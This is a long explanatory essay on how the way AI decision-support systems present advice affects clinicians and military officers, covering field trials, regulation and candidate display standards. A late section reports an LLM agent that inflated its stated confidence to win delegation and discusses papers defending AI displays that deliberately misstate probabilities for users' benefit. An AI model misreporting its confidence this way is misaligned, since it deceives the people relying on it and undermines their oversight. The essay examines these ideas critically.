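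The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. By the same kind of calculation, the effect of correct labels on the odds of a right decision in those clips, compared with incorrect labels, could have been anywhere from roughly halving them to slightly more than doubling them. Dobos and colleagues had also warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

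The researchers suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves to a machine's output. This could explain why the trainees gave the labels so little weight while some officers in Gaza reportedly accepted Lavender's lists. A gunner can look at the object in a stranger's hand, but an officer can't see whether someone belongs to a militant group and, without opening the intelligence file, has no evidence to check the score against.

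### Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

The best field evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who are not physicians, treat most patients. Its assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the notes during a visit. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice the clinician can choose to open, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge a serious problem before continuing. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinician describes a yellow alert with advice to check the heart of a baby who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

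*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, describes how much the design mattered. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button for advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. For the second, the designers considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The designers instead ran the check when a clinician finished a section of the notes. They also added the green tick, because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

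Penda then gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians rated the notes from a sample without knowing who had the tool. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as the software would have shown one to clinicians without it. Penda made the software faster, adjusted the alert thresholds and began coaching clinicians, showing them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while the rate in the comparison group stayed at 40%.

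| Reduction in errors with the tool (95% interval) | First month | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The improvement in treatment is only suggestive (p ≈ 0.07 by a rough calculation from the intervals). Faster software, better thresholds, coaching and practice all came at about the same time, so the study can't show which helped. The colours were the same in both periods, and every clinician with the tool saw them.

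When early versions of the tool raised too many red alerts, clinicians began to ignore them. But clinicians with the tool also seem to have learned what triggered a red alert and dealt with it in advance. Over time, the share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share hardly changed among clinicians without the tool.

Physicians still found an error in 34% of cases where the final check of the treatment showed a green tick, compared with 68% where the check was red. Some of these "errors" are differences of opinion, since the physicians agreed with one another only modestly. Even so, a tick that means "no concerns" could reassure a clinician about a poor plan. Testing this would require comparing clinicians who see the tick with clinicians who see a neutral sign that the check has finished.

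A later trial followed patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without an almost identical tool, this time with no added incentives to use it. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports that one of the researchers estimated a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

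An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. These clinicians were much more prone to under-reliance than to automation bias when they had real patients and a pop-up they could not skip.

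This fits the laboratory results on timing. An AI Consult alert appears after the clinician has written something down, so it resembles a human-first design, in which people tend to keep their own answers. Time pressure probably contributed too, since a clinical officer at Penda may see five or six patients an hour, and acting on an alert takes longer than acknowledging it.

### Whether physicians copied a chatbot

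In a trial at two Chinese hospitals, specialists received the AI's opinion before seeing the patient. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, assigned 2,069 patients either to talk to a chatbot before their appointment or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history, suggested tests and possible diagnoses. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes after a chatbot conversation and 4.4 minutes without one.

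To look for copying, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of physicians who had seen a report from those of physicians who had not. It did hardly better than chance. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly either. Reviewers also rated the notes much lower than the chatbot's reports, though the two should have been about equally good if physicians had been adopting its text.

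However, the researchers had made copying difficult. Physicians read the report on the patient's phone and would have had to retype any text they wanted to use. The trial therefore can't show what they would do if the same text were already in the patient's record, as it is with AI-drafted notes. A comparison of several hundred notes could also miss a few cases in which a physician adopted a wrong diagnosis.

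Physicians spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, less than the 20 seconds reported for Lavender. But they then talked to the patient and could find out that a report was wrong. The time an operator spends on the AI's output is therefore a poor measure of reliance unless we also know what other evidence the operator consults.

### Who answers for the error

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, directly varied how responsibility was assigned. They had 96 Chinese physicians diagnose ten written cases, see advice from GPT-5.2 and then decide whether to revise their answers. One group read no specific statement about responsibility. A second read that the physician was fully responsible, and a third that the physician and the AI developer shared responsibility equally. The fourth had "dynamic" responsibility,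 with reminders of accountability when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| | No statement | Full | Equal | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses correct | 59.2% | 59.6% | 49.6% | 71.7% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy, in points | 15.0 | 19.3 | 38.3 | 4.0 |

The estimated effect of full responsibility on accuracy was close to zero, but the interval runs from 9 points worse to 10 points better. Sharing responsibility significantly worsened the match between confidence and accuracy, and may also have lowered accuracy (p = 0.07). Dynamic responsibility raised accuracy by 12.5 points (interval 4.3 to 20.7).

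The dynamic group's advantage may come more from framing than from liability. Physicians prompted at the moment of disagreement know which case to reconsider, and a prompt that didn't mention responsibility might work as well, but Liu and Wu did not test one. It is also unclear why physicians in the equal and dynamic groups finished 22 points apart when they revised their answers about equally often. Each group had only 24 physicians, so the result needs replication.

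More importantly, nobody in the experiment could be sued or lose a licence. The experiment measured the effect of reading about responsibility, and fear of a real lawsuit could have a much stronger effect. Penda's coaching came closer to real accountability because managers could see which clinicians left alerts unresolved. This gave clinicians a reason to comply whether or not a particular alert was right.

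### Separating the frame from the volume

A better frame can reduce the share of wrong advice that operators accept while the total number of errors rises. Let N be the number of recommendations, e the share that are wrong and m the share of those wrong ones that operators accept. The number of wrong recommendations accepted is then

N·e·m.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a month, 10% are wrong, and operators accept 40% of the wrong ones. They then act on 40 wrong recommendations a month. A better display that halves that acceptance rate reduces this to 20. If the organisation then raises the number of recommendations to 5,000 a month, the total rises to 100, even though each operator judges better than before.

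Framing mainly affects m. Time pressure can raise m as well, but the reports from Gaza and Iran are mostly about N and the rules commanders set. The Post reported that, according to a former Israeli chief of staff, AI had taken his forces from 50 new targets in Gaza a year to 100 a day. Shereshevsky argues that such growth is dangerous even if every target is lawful, because armies used to leave many lawful targets alone only because they lacked the capacity to find them. Changing the display would not address that danger. The Penda studies compare having the tool with not having it, so they don't isolate framing either. In this section, only the studies of the Australian labels and the responsibility prompts varied what operators saw while keeping the underlying task the same, and both were simulations.

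To isolate the effect of framing in the field, an organisation would have to randomly assign displays to operators who have the same workload and follow the same rules. Penda could easily do this by showing borderline problems as yellow bells to some clinicians and as red pop-ups to others, then having physicians judge whether each response was right. If clinicians fully follow about 20% of alerts, roughly 600 reviewed alerts per display would be enough to detect a rise to 27%, or somewhat more to allow for differences between clinicians, so the trial wouldn't need 139,000 patients. Comparing busy and quiet shifts within each group would show whether time pressure changes the effect.

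Armed forces can't randomise real strikes in this way, but they could randomise displays in long exercises with planted false targets. In real operations, they could log what the screen showed, how long the officer looked at it, which other sources they opened and what later investigation found. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises military units to document system flaws and user mistakes. That would help, but those records would contain only the errors that somebody noticed. To estimate m, investigators would also have to audit a random sample of approvals that raised no complaint.

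## What laws, regulators and armed forces require

Regulators can try to improve decisions made with AI advice through the model, the display or the operator's training. Most rules on AI advice concern the model or the training. Those that cover the display usually require only that people can understand it, and few rules require anyone to measure how it affects decisions.

### When American medical software escapes regulation

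The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can legally be one. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or provides recommendations.
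4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of these criteria is a device, and FDA can require its maker to get authorisation before selling it. The way software presents advice therefore helps determine whether FDA regulates it. The exception is software that analyses images, which fails the first criterion however it presents its advice.

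FDA has issued guidance, which is not legally binding, on how it applies the criteria. The table compares the 2022 version of that guidance with the current one, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
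| Risk score for a disease | Fails the third criterion | Can benefit from the same leniency |
| Ranked list of options | Can pass | Can pass |
| Time-critical decision | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth |
| Automation bias | More likely with a single answer than with a list, and under time pressure | More likely under time pressure |

FDA published the revision on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions. *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rules when software gives a single recommendation. It has not accepted that a single recommendation satisfies the third criterion, and it could reverse that decision.

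Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from another law firm, objects that FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. Much more evidence now exists, but it doesn't clearly favour lists over single answers. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists, for example, repeated the AI's mistakes more often with a list than with a single reasoned diagnosis, although the AI was wrong about different cases in the two formats. The 2022 approach was also easy to satisfy, since a ranked list could pass and a developer could put four weaker options under the same recommendation.

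FDA does not define "time-critical", but its examples suggest where the boundary lies. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event can benefit from the leniency, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is always a device. FDA reasons that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Device status lets FDA examine the alarm but doesn't in itself require a change to its wording or colour.

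For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended patients, the inputs, and how the developer built and tested the algorithm. The output should also give relevant facts about the individual patient and show which expected data are missing. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests what to do after a mammogram report. It fails the criterion because the doctor can't see which inputs it used, what data it was trained on or which variables influenced the recommendation.

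Developers can put much of this information in a manual, even if nobody opens it during a consultation. The criterion concerns whether professionals could check the advice, not whether they actually do. In Nagendran and colleagues' study, giving intensive-care doctors a list of the AI's reasons had no detectable effect on the doses they chose. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but does not specify which.

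### What FDA expects of medical devices

Makers of medical devices have to give FDA evidence that their products are safe and effective. For AI-enabled devices, FDA's draft guidance recommends that they describe the intended users, the workflow and the degree of automation (FDA, 2025). Taylor (2026) reports that the agency plans to finish this guidance over the coming year and to draft guidance on generative AI, on which it requested public comments in an August discussion paper (FDA, 2026).

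*Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles the FDA wrote with the Canadian and British regulators, gives more detail on presentation. It recommends telling users about known biases and failure modes, giving the model's reasoning when this is available and easy to understand, and including confidence intervals for the outputs. A doctor can judge how precise an estimate is from "30% risk, with an interval from 20% to 45%", but not from the kind of confidence figure used in most experiments, such as "92% confident".

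The principles also suggest on-screen warnings at high-risk steps, or when the input has certain features. The second kind could show an operator which cases to doubt. But the three regulators offer all of this as good practice to consider, so a maker can ignore it without breaking any rule.

### Usability testing under IEC 62366

The international standard IEC 62366-1 sets out a process for designing a medical device's user interface. The maker identifies mistakes users could make, works out which could cause harm, tests early designs, and tests the finished interface with people like its intended users. The standard is voluntary, but the FDA recognises it, and makers widely use it to support applications for approval.

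IEC 62366-1 governs the display more directly than any of FDA's guidance, but it is a standard for the design process and doesn't specify whether to show a confidence figure or list the reasons for a recommendation. It also sets no general limit on how many test users may make a dangerous mistake, so the maker must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The standard does not make clear whether following bad advice counts as a use error. It defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a different result from the one the maker intended or the user expected. A doctor who gives the wrong drug because the software recommended it seems to fit this definition, but the standard excludes unexpected results caused by a malfunction. If a maker states that its model is right 92% of the time, the model is arguably not malfunctioning when it is wrong in the other 8% of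 cases. The maker could still treat these errors as a matter of model accuracy rather than as use errors. It might then test only whether doctors can read and operate the screen, and never show them a wrong recommendation.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that sell high-risk AI systems and on organisations that use them. High-risk systems include many medical devices and the software used to dispatch emergency services, so a European version of the crisis-line model would probably count as high-risk. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

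Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and the circumstances in which its use may create risks. They must also include information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable".

Article 14 requires the maker to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The maker must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, particularly if the system gives recommendations. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

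Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer by amending the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency dispatch. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

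The duty on automation bias is the most explicit in any of these laws, but it requires awareness of the bias rather than good decisions. A maker might try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual, a training module or a notice on the screen. Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest such a warning probably helps, but only a little.

A regulator could take the stricter view that someone who approves nearly all of a system's mistakes isn't overseeing it "effectively". The Act's wording would support that view, but it doesn't specify how many mistakes an overseer must catch. Technical standards could specify this, because companies that follow standards recognised under the Act are presumed to comply with it.

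### American weapons and their screens

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, requires that weapons with autonomous functions allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also requires realistic testing and training.

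The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, though the software may find and rank the candidates. Because the directive is about weapon systems, it probably doesn't cover a program that gives a staff officer a list of targets but isn't connected to a weapon.

The directive distinguishes management by consent from management by exception more sharply than any of the other rules do. A weapon that selects and engages targets unless somebody intervenes counts as autonomous, even if an operator is watching. Senior officials must normally approve such weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle. Patriot in automatic mode appears to qualify when it defends a base against missiles, although it shot down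 the F/A-18 during that kind of operation.

MIL-STD-1472, the US military's human-engineering standard, gives far more detail about equipment. The standard, whose Revision H dates from 2020, binds a contractor only if the contract cites it, and mostly deals with whether people can see, hear, reach and operate things. Its long-standing colour code, for example, uses green to show that conditions are satisfactory and the operator may go ahead. The green light in the Israeli software that estimated how many residents remained would have matched this code, although the American standard did not apply to it. The code keeps the meaning of green consistent, but whoever sets the threshold for a green light decides how many people may still be at home.

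### International commitments on military AI

More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under Provision G, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The provision is not legally binding and sets no requirements for how systems display their recommendations.

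A United Nations group of government experts has produced similar wording in talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In the group's December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and train their personnel. ICRC (2026), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes a later draft that requires weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

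The group's chair told delegates that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In another transcript, Türkiye stated that the text's references to human control and judgement create no new legal standards.

In November, a conference of the convention's members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked negotiations under the convention's consensus rule. The experts instead have until the end of 2028 to write "an instrument", and states will then decide whether it binds them. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate".

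Even a binding version might not cover most of the systems discussed here. The December draft applies to weapons that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. If an officer approves each strike, as the Israeli military says its officers do, the software is outside that definition, however little attention the officer pays. Other international law still requires the officer to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, but that duty includes no rules on what a screen should show.

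### One display under every rule

Suppose a screen shows one recommended action with "92%" beside it and no reasons. In a hospital the action is to start a particular antibiotic, and in a military headquarters it is to strike a particular building.

| Rule | Does it apply? | What it would demand |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's exemption for decision support | Yes, if the antibiotic decision isn't urgent and the software analyses no images or signals | Information about the inputs, the testing and the individual patient, or else treatment as a device |
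| IEC 62366-1 | If the maker adopts it | Tests with users, and changes if these reveal unacceptable risks |
| EU AI Act | To the hospital, probably from August 2028; never to a purely military system | A way to interpret the 92%, stated accuracy, the ability to override, and awareness of automation bias |
| Directive 3000.09 | If the screen is part of an American weapon system | An interface that trained operators understand, with status information and clear controls |
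| MIL-STD-1472 | If an American military contract cites it | Legible text and consistent colours, labels and controls |
| Political Declaration | To the headquarters, if its state has endorsed the declaration | Training |
| UN draft | No, if an officer approves each strike | Nothing |

The antibiotic display comes close to one of FDA's examples of leniency, in which software recommends a single drug based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, but it would not qualify because it gives no reasons. FDA's exemption is therefore the strongest incentive in the table to explain a recommendation, though the maker could instead leave the screen unchanged and seek authorisation for it as a device. If the patient might have sepsis and the doctor had to act within the hour, adding reasons wouldn't make the display exempt.

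The military display faces much weaker requirements. In a stand-alone targeting program used by American officers, it would probably only have to meet the contract's specifications, and the officers should receive training under the Political Declaration. If the display were connected to a weapon, Directive 3000.09 would apply, but the directive doesn't require the display to give reasons or explain the score.

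### What the rules leave open

The 92% could be the chance that this recommendation is right, the system's overall accuracy in testing, or the chance that the patient has a bacterial infection. If it is the chance of infection, and the antibiotic works against 80% of such infections, the chance that the drug will help is only about 74%. Article 13 comes closest to requiring an explanation of the figure, because it requires that users be able to interpret the output. None of these rules requires that the system be right in about 92% of the cases it marks 92%. Directive 203 defines probability words, but for intelligence analysts. FDA and the EU expect the system's overall accuracy to be published, but that doesn't show whether high-scoring answers are more reliable than low-scoring ones.

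The rules also don't require tests of how operators respond to wrong advice. Suppose operators accept 30% of wrong recommendations with one display and 80% with another. Both displays could be legible, understandable and easy to override, and come with the same manual and training. A manufacturer that followed IEC 62366-1 might discover the difference if it chose to include wrong advice in its tests, but the standard would not require it to publish the two figures.

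The rules also do not specify whether an operator should record a judgement before seeing the advice. Article 14 protects the ability to override a recommendation, but a radiologist has that ability whether they see the recommendation before or after looking at the scan.

The FDA, the EU, the Political Declaration and the UN draft all name automation bias, which is relying too much on automated advice, but none of them names the rejection of good advice. In the Kenyan clinics, the bigger problem was clinicians disregarding sound red alerts. A maker could reduce over-reliance by making such alerts easier to ignore, and so satisfy every clause on automation bias, even if more patients went without the treatment they needed.

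## Arguments over what a standard should demand

Someone who wants regulators to do more than require understandable displays could argue as follows:

1. Every display moves some choices.
2. Designers can learn in which direction.
3. Anyone who can foresee an influence is answerable for it.
4. Testing the model alone is therefore not enough.

### The premises and the objections to them

Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, use the term "choice architect" for anyone who arranges the setting in which people make a decision, and point out that even features people don't notice can influence them. A list of diagnoses has to start with one of them, and a risk has to be worded in some way. Thaler (2008), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, states in a subtitle that it is impossible not to nudge.

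But a real influence can still be too small to regulate. In a study by Nagendran and colleagues, intensive-care doctors chose much the same doses whether or not they saw a list of the AI's reasons. The first premise justifies attention to features that have changed high-stakes decisions in experiments, such as a named action or a default, but not to every colour and font.

Designers might also treat the premise as an excuse, arguing that nobody can blame them for what they can't avoid. The philosopher Robert Noggle answers this in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, with the example of a man on a packed subway train. The man can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job off the train just before the doors close.

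The second premise has direct support. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained software to predict how people would respond to an AI's advice and explanations. It predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task.

However, findings about one group may not hold for another. Written explanations made lay people better at judging moles but seemed to make primary care physicians worse at diagnosing skin diseases, so a designer who tests on crowd workers could draw the wrong conclusion about clinicians. This counts against requiring one form for everybody, but it strengthens the case for testing a display on the people who will use it.

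The third premise is the most open to dispute. Most people would blame readers who misapply a textbook, even if its author could foresee that some would. Operators are likewise free to reject advice. But a manufacturer may know things that an operator can't. Suppose its tests show that nurses accept 80% of wrong advice under a red banner and 30% under a grey one, a difference no nurse could discover on the ward.

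Answerability can also be shared. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, warn that British clinicians could become "liability sinks", taking the blame for harm that an AI system's designers helped cause. They argue that clinicians should remain responsible but developers should share the liability, partly because developers may be better placed to fix the system.

Someone who accepts all three premises might still think that training would do more than design. In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians left far fewer red alerts unresolved after coaching, faster software and new thresholds, although the colours stayed the same. But a test of the model alone measures neither the effect of training nor the effect of the display.

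*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) gives an example of an assumption developers must make without such tests. When software withholds its least certain advice, developers often estimate the results as if clinicians would decide exactly as they would with no AI. Clinicians who know that advice has been withheld may decide differently. The conclusion therefore holds, provided that "the display" means the display as used by operators trained as they will be in practice.

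### Five candidate standards

A standard could require AI recommendations to take a particular form or produce a particular result. A manufacturer could easily comply with any of these five requirements without improving anyone's decisions.

| Standard | How to comply without improving decisions |
|---|---|
| Show calibrated confidence | Put the system's average accuracy beside every recommendation |
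| Describe and do not prescribe | Replace the instruction with a flag that local rules turn into one |
| Have the operator judge first | Accept any first answer, so that hurried operators click one at random |
| Require reasons | Have a language model write a plausible case for every answer |
| Test operator and display together | Plant only errors that are easy to spot |

The best argument for requiring an AI to show calibrated confidence is that it can help operators see which advice to doubt. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people used an AI first on its own and then with an added form of support. Those who were shown the AI's confidence then followed right advice more and wrong advice less. Practice alone probably doesn't explain this, because another group, who reflected on their own confidence instead, hardly changed.

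The main weakness of requiring confidence figures is that even accurate ones don't help operators who do worse than the AI when it is unsure, as Zhang and colleagues' crowd workers did. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that seeing the AI's confidence can also shift people's confidence in their own judgement towards it, which makes their doubts less useful as a check.

Someone would also have to audit the figures. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an AI agent that benefits when a user delegates work to it, and a language model in that role severely inflated its confidence in nearly every situation. *Position* (2026) suggests comparing what a model states with its internal probabilities. This comparison would expose a model that exaggerates to please, but internal probabilities can be badly wrong too, so auditors would need to compare the figures with outcomes as well.

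In the icing experiment, wrong information did more harm when the display also told pilots what to do. Lawton and colleagues likewise favor giving information without recommendations, but for different reasons. They had clinicians hold simulated consultations about diabetes and childbirth with several kinds of AI support. The clinicians generally preferred a tool that gave relevant facts, such as the risk of a uterine rupture, but no recommendation. Another of their reasons is that a clinician who rejects the AI's advice may have to justify this in court if the patient comes to harm. They would therefore keep recommendations out of clinics only until product liability law changes.

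Liking a display is weak evidence that it works, since helicopter pilots liked the one that worked worst for them. The larger problem is that a display that only describes the situation, without recommending an action, may leave a busy operator too much to work out. In the Dutch anaesthesia studies, patients benefited only after the software began to recommend treatment.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice protects an independent opinion and lets an institution see what the advice changed, but people stick to their first answers. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies of diagnosis. It measured self-anchoring by dividing the odds that a clinician kept a wrong answer despite correct advice by the odds that correct advice led them to fix it. For MRI scans, the ratio was 6.94. Agreement between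 clinicians and AI reached 81% in these studies, so a hospital that tracked only agreement could easily miss the problem.

**Reasons.** When an AI gives reasons for its recommendation, an operator who knows the subject can check them against the facts of the case, which isn't possible with a percentage. But reasons also make the recommendation more persuasive. In *AI Transparency Paradox* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues paid 257 medical students according to their performance on 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong, so they improve accuracy overall if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would add about 3.4 points. The result is therefore an argument against giving reasons only when the system is poor or its errors are very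 harmful.

A rule that simply required "reasons" would not distinguish explanations that help people from those that only make them more confident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Gor and colleagues cite other work in which explanations helped when they showed where the AI might fail.

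**Joint tests.** The fifth standard does not prescribe a form, but requires the manufacturer to report how often operators accept right advice, reject right advice, accept wrong advice and reject wrong advice. The best argument for it is that it measures the decisions regulators care about and lets different groups have different displays. The manufacturer should report the four figures separately for each kind of advice, such as "recall" and "clear", because pooled figures could hide a shift from misses to false alarms like the one Benk and Miller found.

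The main weakness of requiring tests is that good ones need many cases and their results may not apply to real work. Estimating how often operators accept wrong advice, to within 10 percentage points either way, takes about 100 decisions on wrong advice, and more if a few operators make most of them. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, it takes about 2,000 cases to collect 100 errors. Planting extra errors would save time but could make operators unusually wary. A major update to the model could also make the results obsolete.

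Joint tests are still the easiest of the five standards to defend, because a display can fully meet any of the others and make decisions worse. But under a standard based only on results, a display that gets good results by misleading the operator would also pass.

### A display that exaggerates doubt

Suppose a radiologist is right about one kind of scan 75% of the time and the AI is right 70% of the time. The radiologist follows the AI whenever its stated confidence is above 60%. If the display shows the AI's true accuracy, 70%, the radiologist follows the AI and is right 70% of the time. If the display shows 55% instead, the radiologist ignores the AI and is right 75% of the time.

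In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested distortion in the other direction. Crowd workers did tasks such as naming the city in a photograph, then saw an answer they believed came from an AI but was really the average answer of earlier participants. The researchers modelled how people responded to such advice and used the model to decide how far to inflate the advice's stated confidence. Among 100 British participants, inflated figures raised final accuracy by 5.2 points more than unaltered ones.

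The gain is unsurprising, because the advice was generally more accurate than the participants. The researchers' theory also favours understatement when people give advice too much weight. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. They didn't test experts or study how people adapt over time.

Swaminathan and Danks (2023), in *When Can My AI Lie?*, defend deception in a harder case. A doctor's racial bias leads to worse care for some patients, so the software secretly presents their symptoms as more severe. They consider this permissible under five conditions:

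1. The developer has good reason to believe that the doctor's bias harms patients.
2. The developer has good reason to believe that the patients would consent if they knew in advance.
3. The deception has a realistic chance of achieving its aim.
4. The deception is as small as possible.
5. The system minimises its bad effects.

*Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) describes deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. This case is different because the doctor is deceived for the patient's sake. A patient denied proper care might well agree to that deception, and the doctor's autonomy seems a weak reason to leave the patient untreated.

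But if the false severity enters the patient's record, an unbiased colleague may overtreat the patient. The developer must also know the size of the bias, or the correction could overshoot. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that lay people were open to an agent that lies if the lie is guaranteed to help the team, but notes that faulty information makes this hard to guarantee.

Secrecy is a further problem. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025), a study of vehicle displays, found that people who knew deception was possible trusted the display less, whether or not it deceived them. Hospital staff who discovered one false figure could reasonably doubt all the others.

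None of the five conditions requires the developer to show that honest methods have failed, although Swaminathan and Danks mention considering alternatives first. For the scan, the display could show either the AI's 70% beside the radiologist's own record of 75% on such scans, or the message "decide this one without the AI". Both could produce the better decision without a false probability.

If honest displays worked slightly less well, a joint test would show by how much. An accuracy of 74% instead of 75% would mean one more wrong decision in every hundred such scans. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the errors affect patients, but the benefits of honesty extend to every other figure on the screen. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes a strict norm that Anthropic's Claude should convey beliefs with neither more nor less confidence than it has. The same text defines deception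 as creating false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood. A hospital could therefore ask its staff to agree in advance to adjusted scores, as long as it didn't call them probabilities.

### When influence becomes manipulation

Thaler and Sunstein call a feature of the setting a "nudge" if it steers people predictably without forbidding options or greatly changing incentives. Whether a nudge is manipulative depends on how it works. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. Influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. They don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, but they think putting healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, though perhaps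 justified.

By this definition, showing the false 55% is manipulation even though it improves the decision. A default of 10 tablets is harder to classify, since doctors can see the number but may not notice its influence. A hospital can largely remove the objection by announcing the default and its purpose. Disclosure is a useful test for other displays too, because a frame that would stop working once operators knew about it probably depends on concealment.

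*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that defining manipulation as hidden influence catches too much and also misses important cases. A pop-up that returns every minute until a clinician agrees is not hidden, but it resembles nagging, which many people would call manipulative. Noggle's own theory covers both hidden and open manipulation because it defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a false belief or a choice that people make against their better judgement to make the pressure stop.

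Michael Klenk's account of manipulation, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits software companies especially well. Klenk argues that people manipulate others when they influence them without caring whether their method reveals good reasons to act. A company that picks whichever alert wording gets the most clicks could therefore be manipulating clinicians even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

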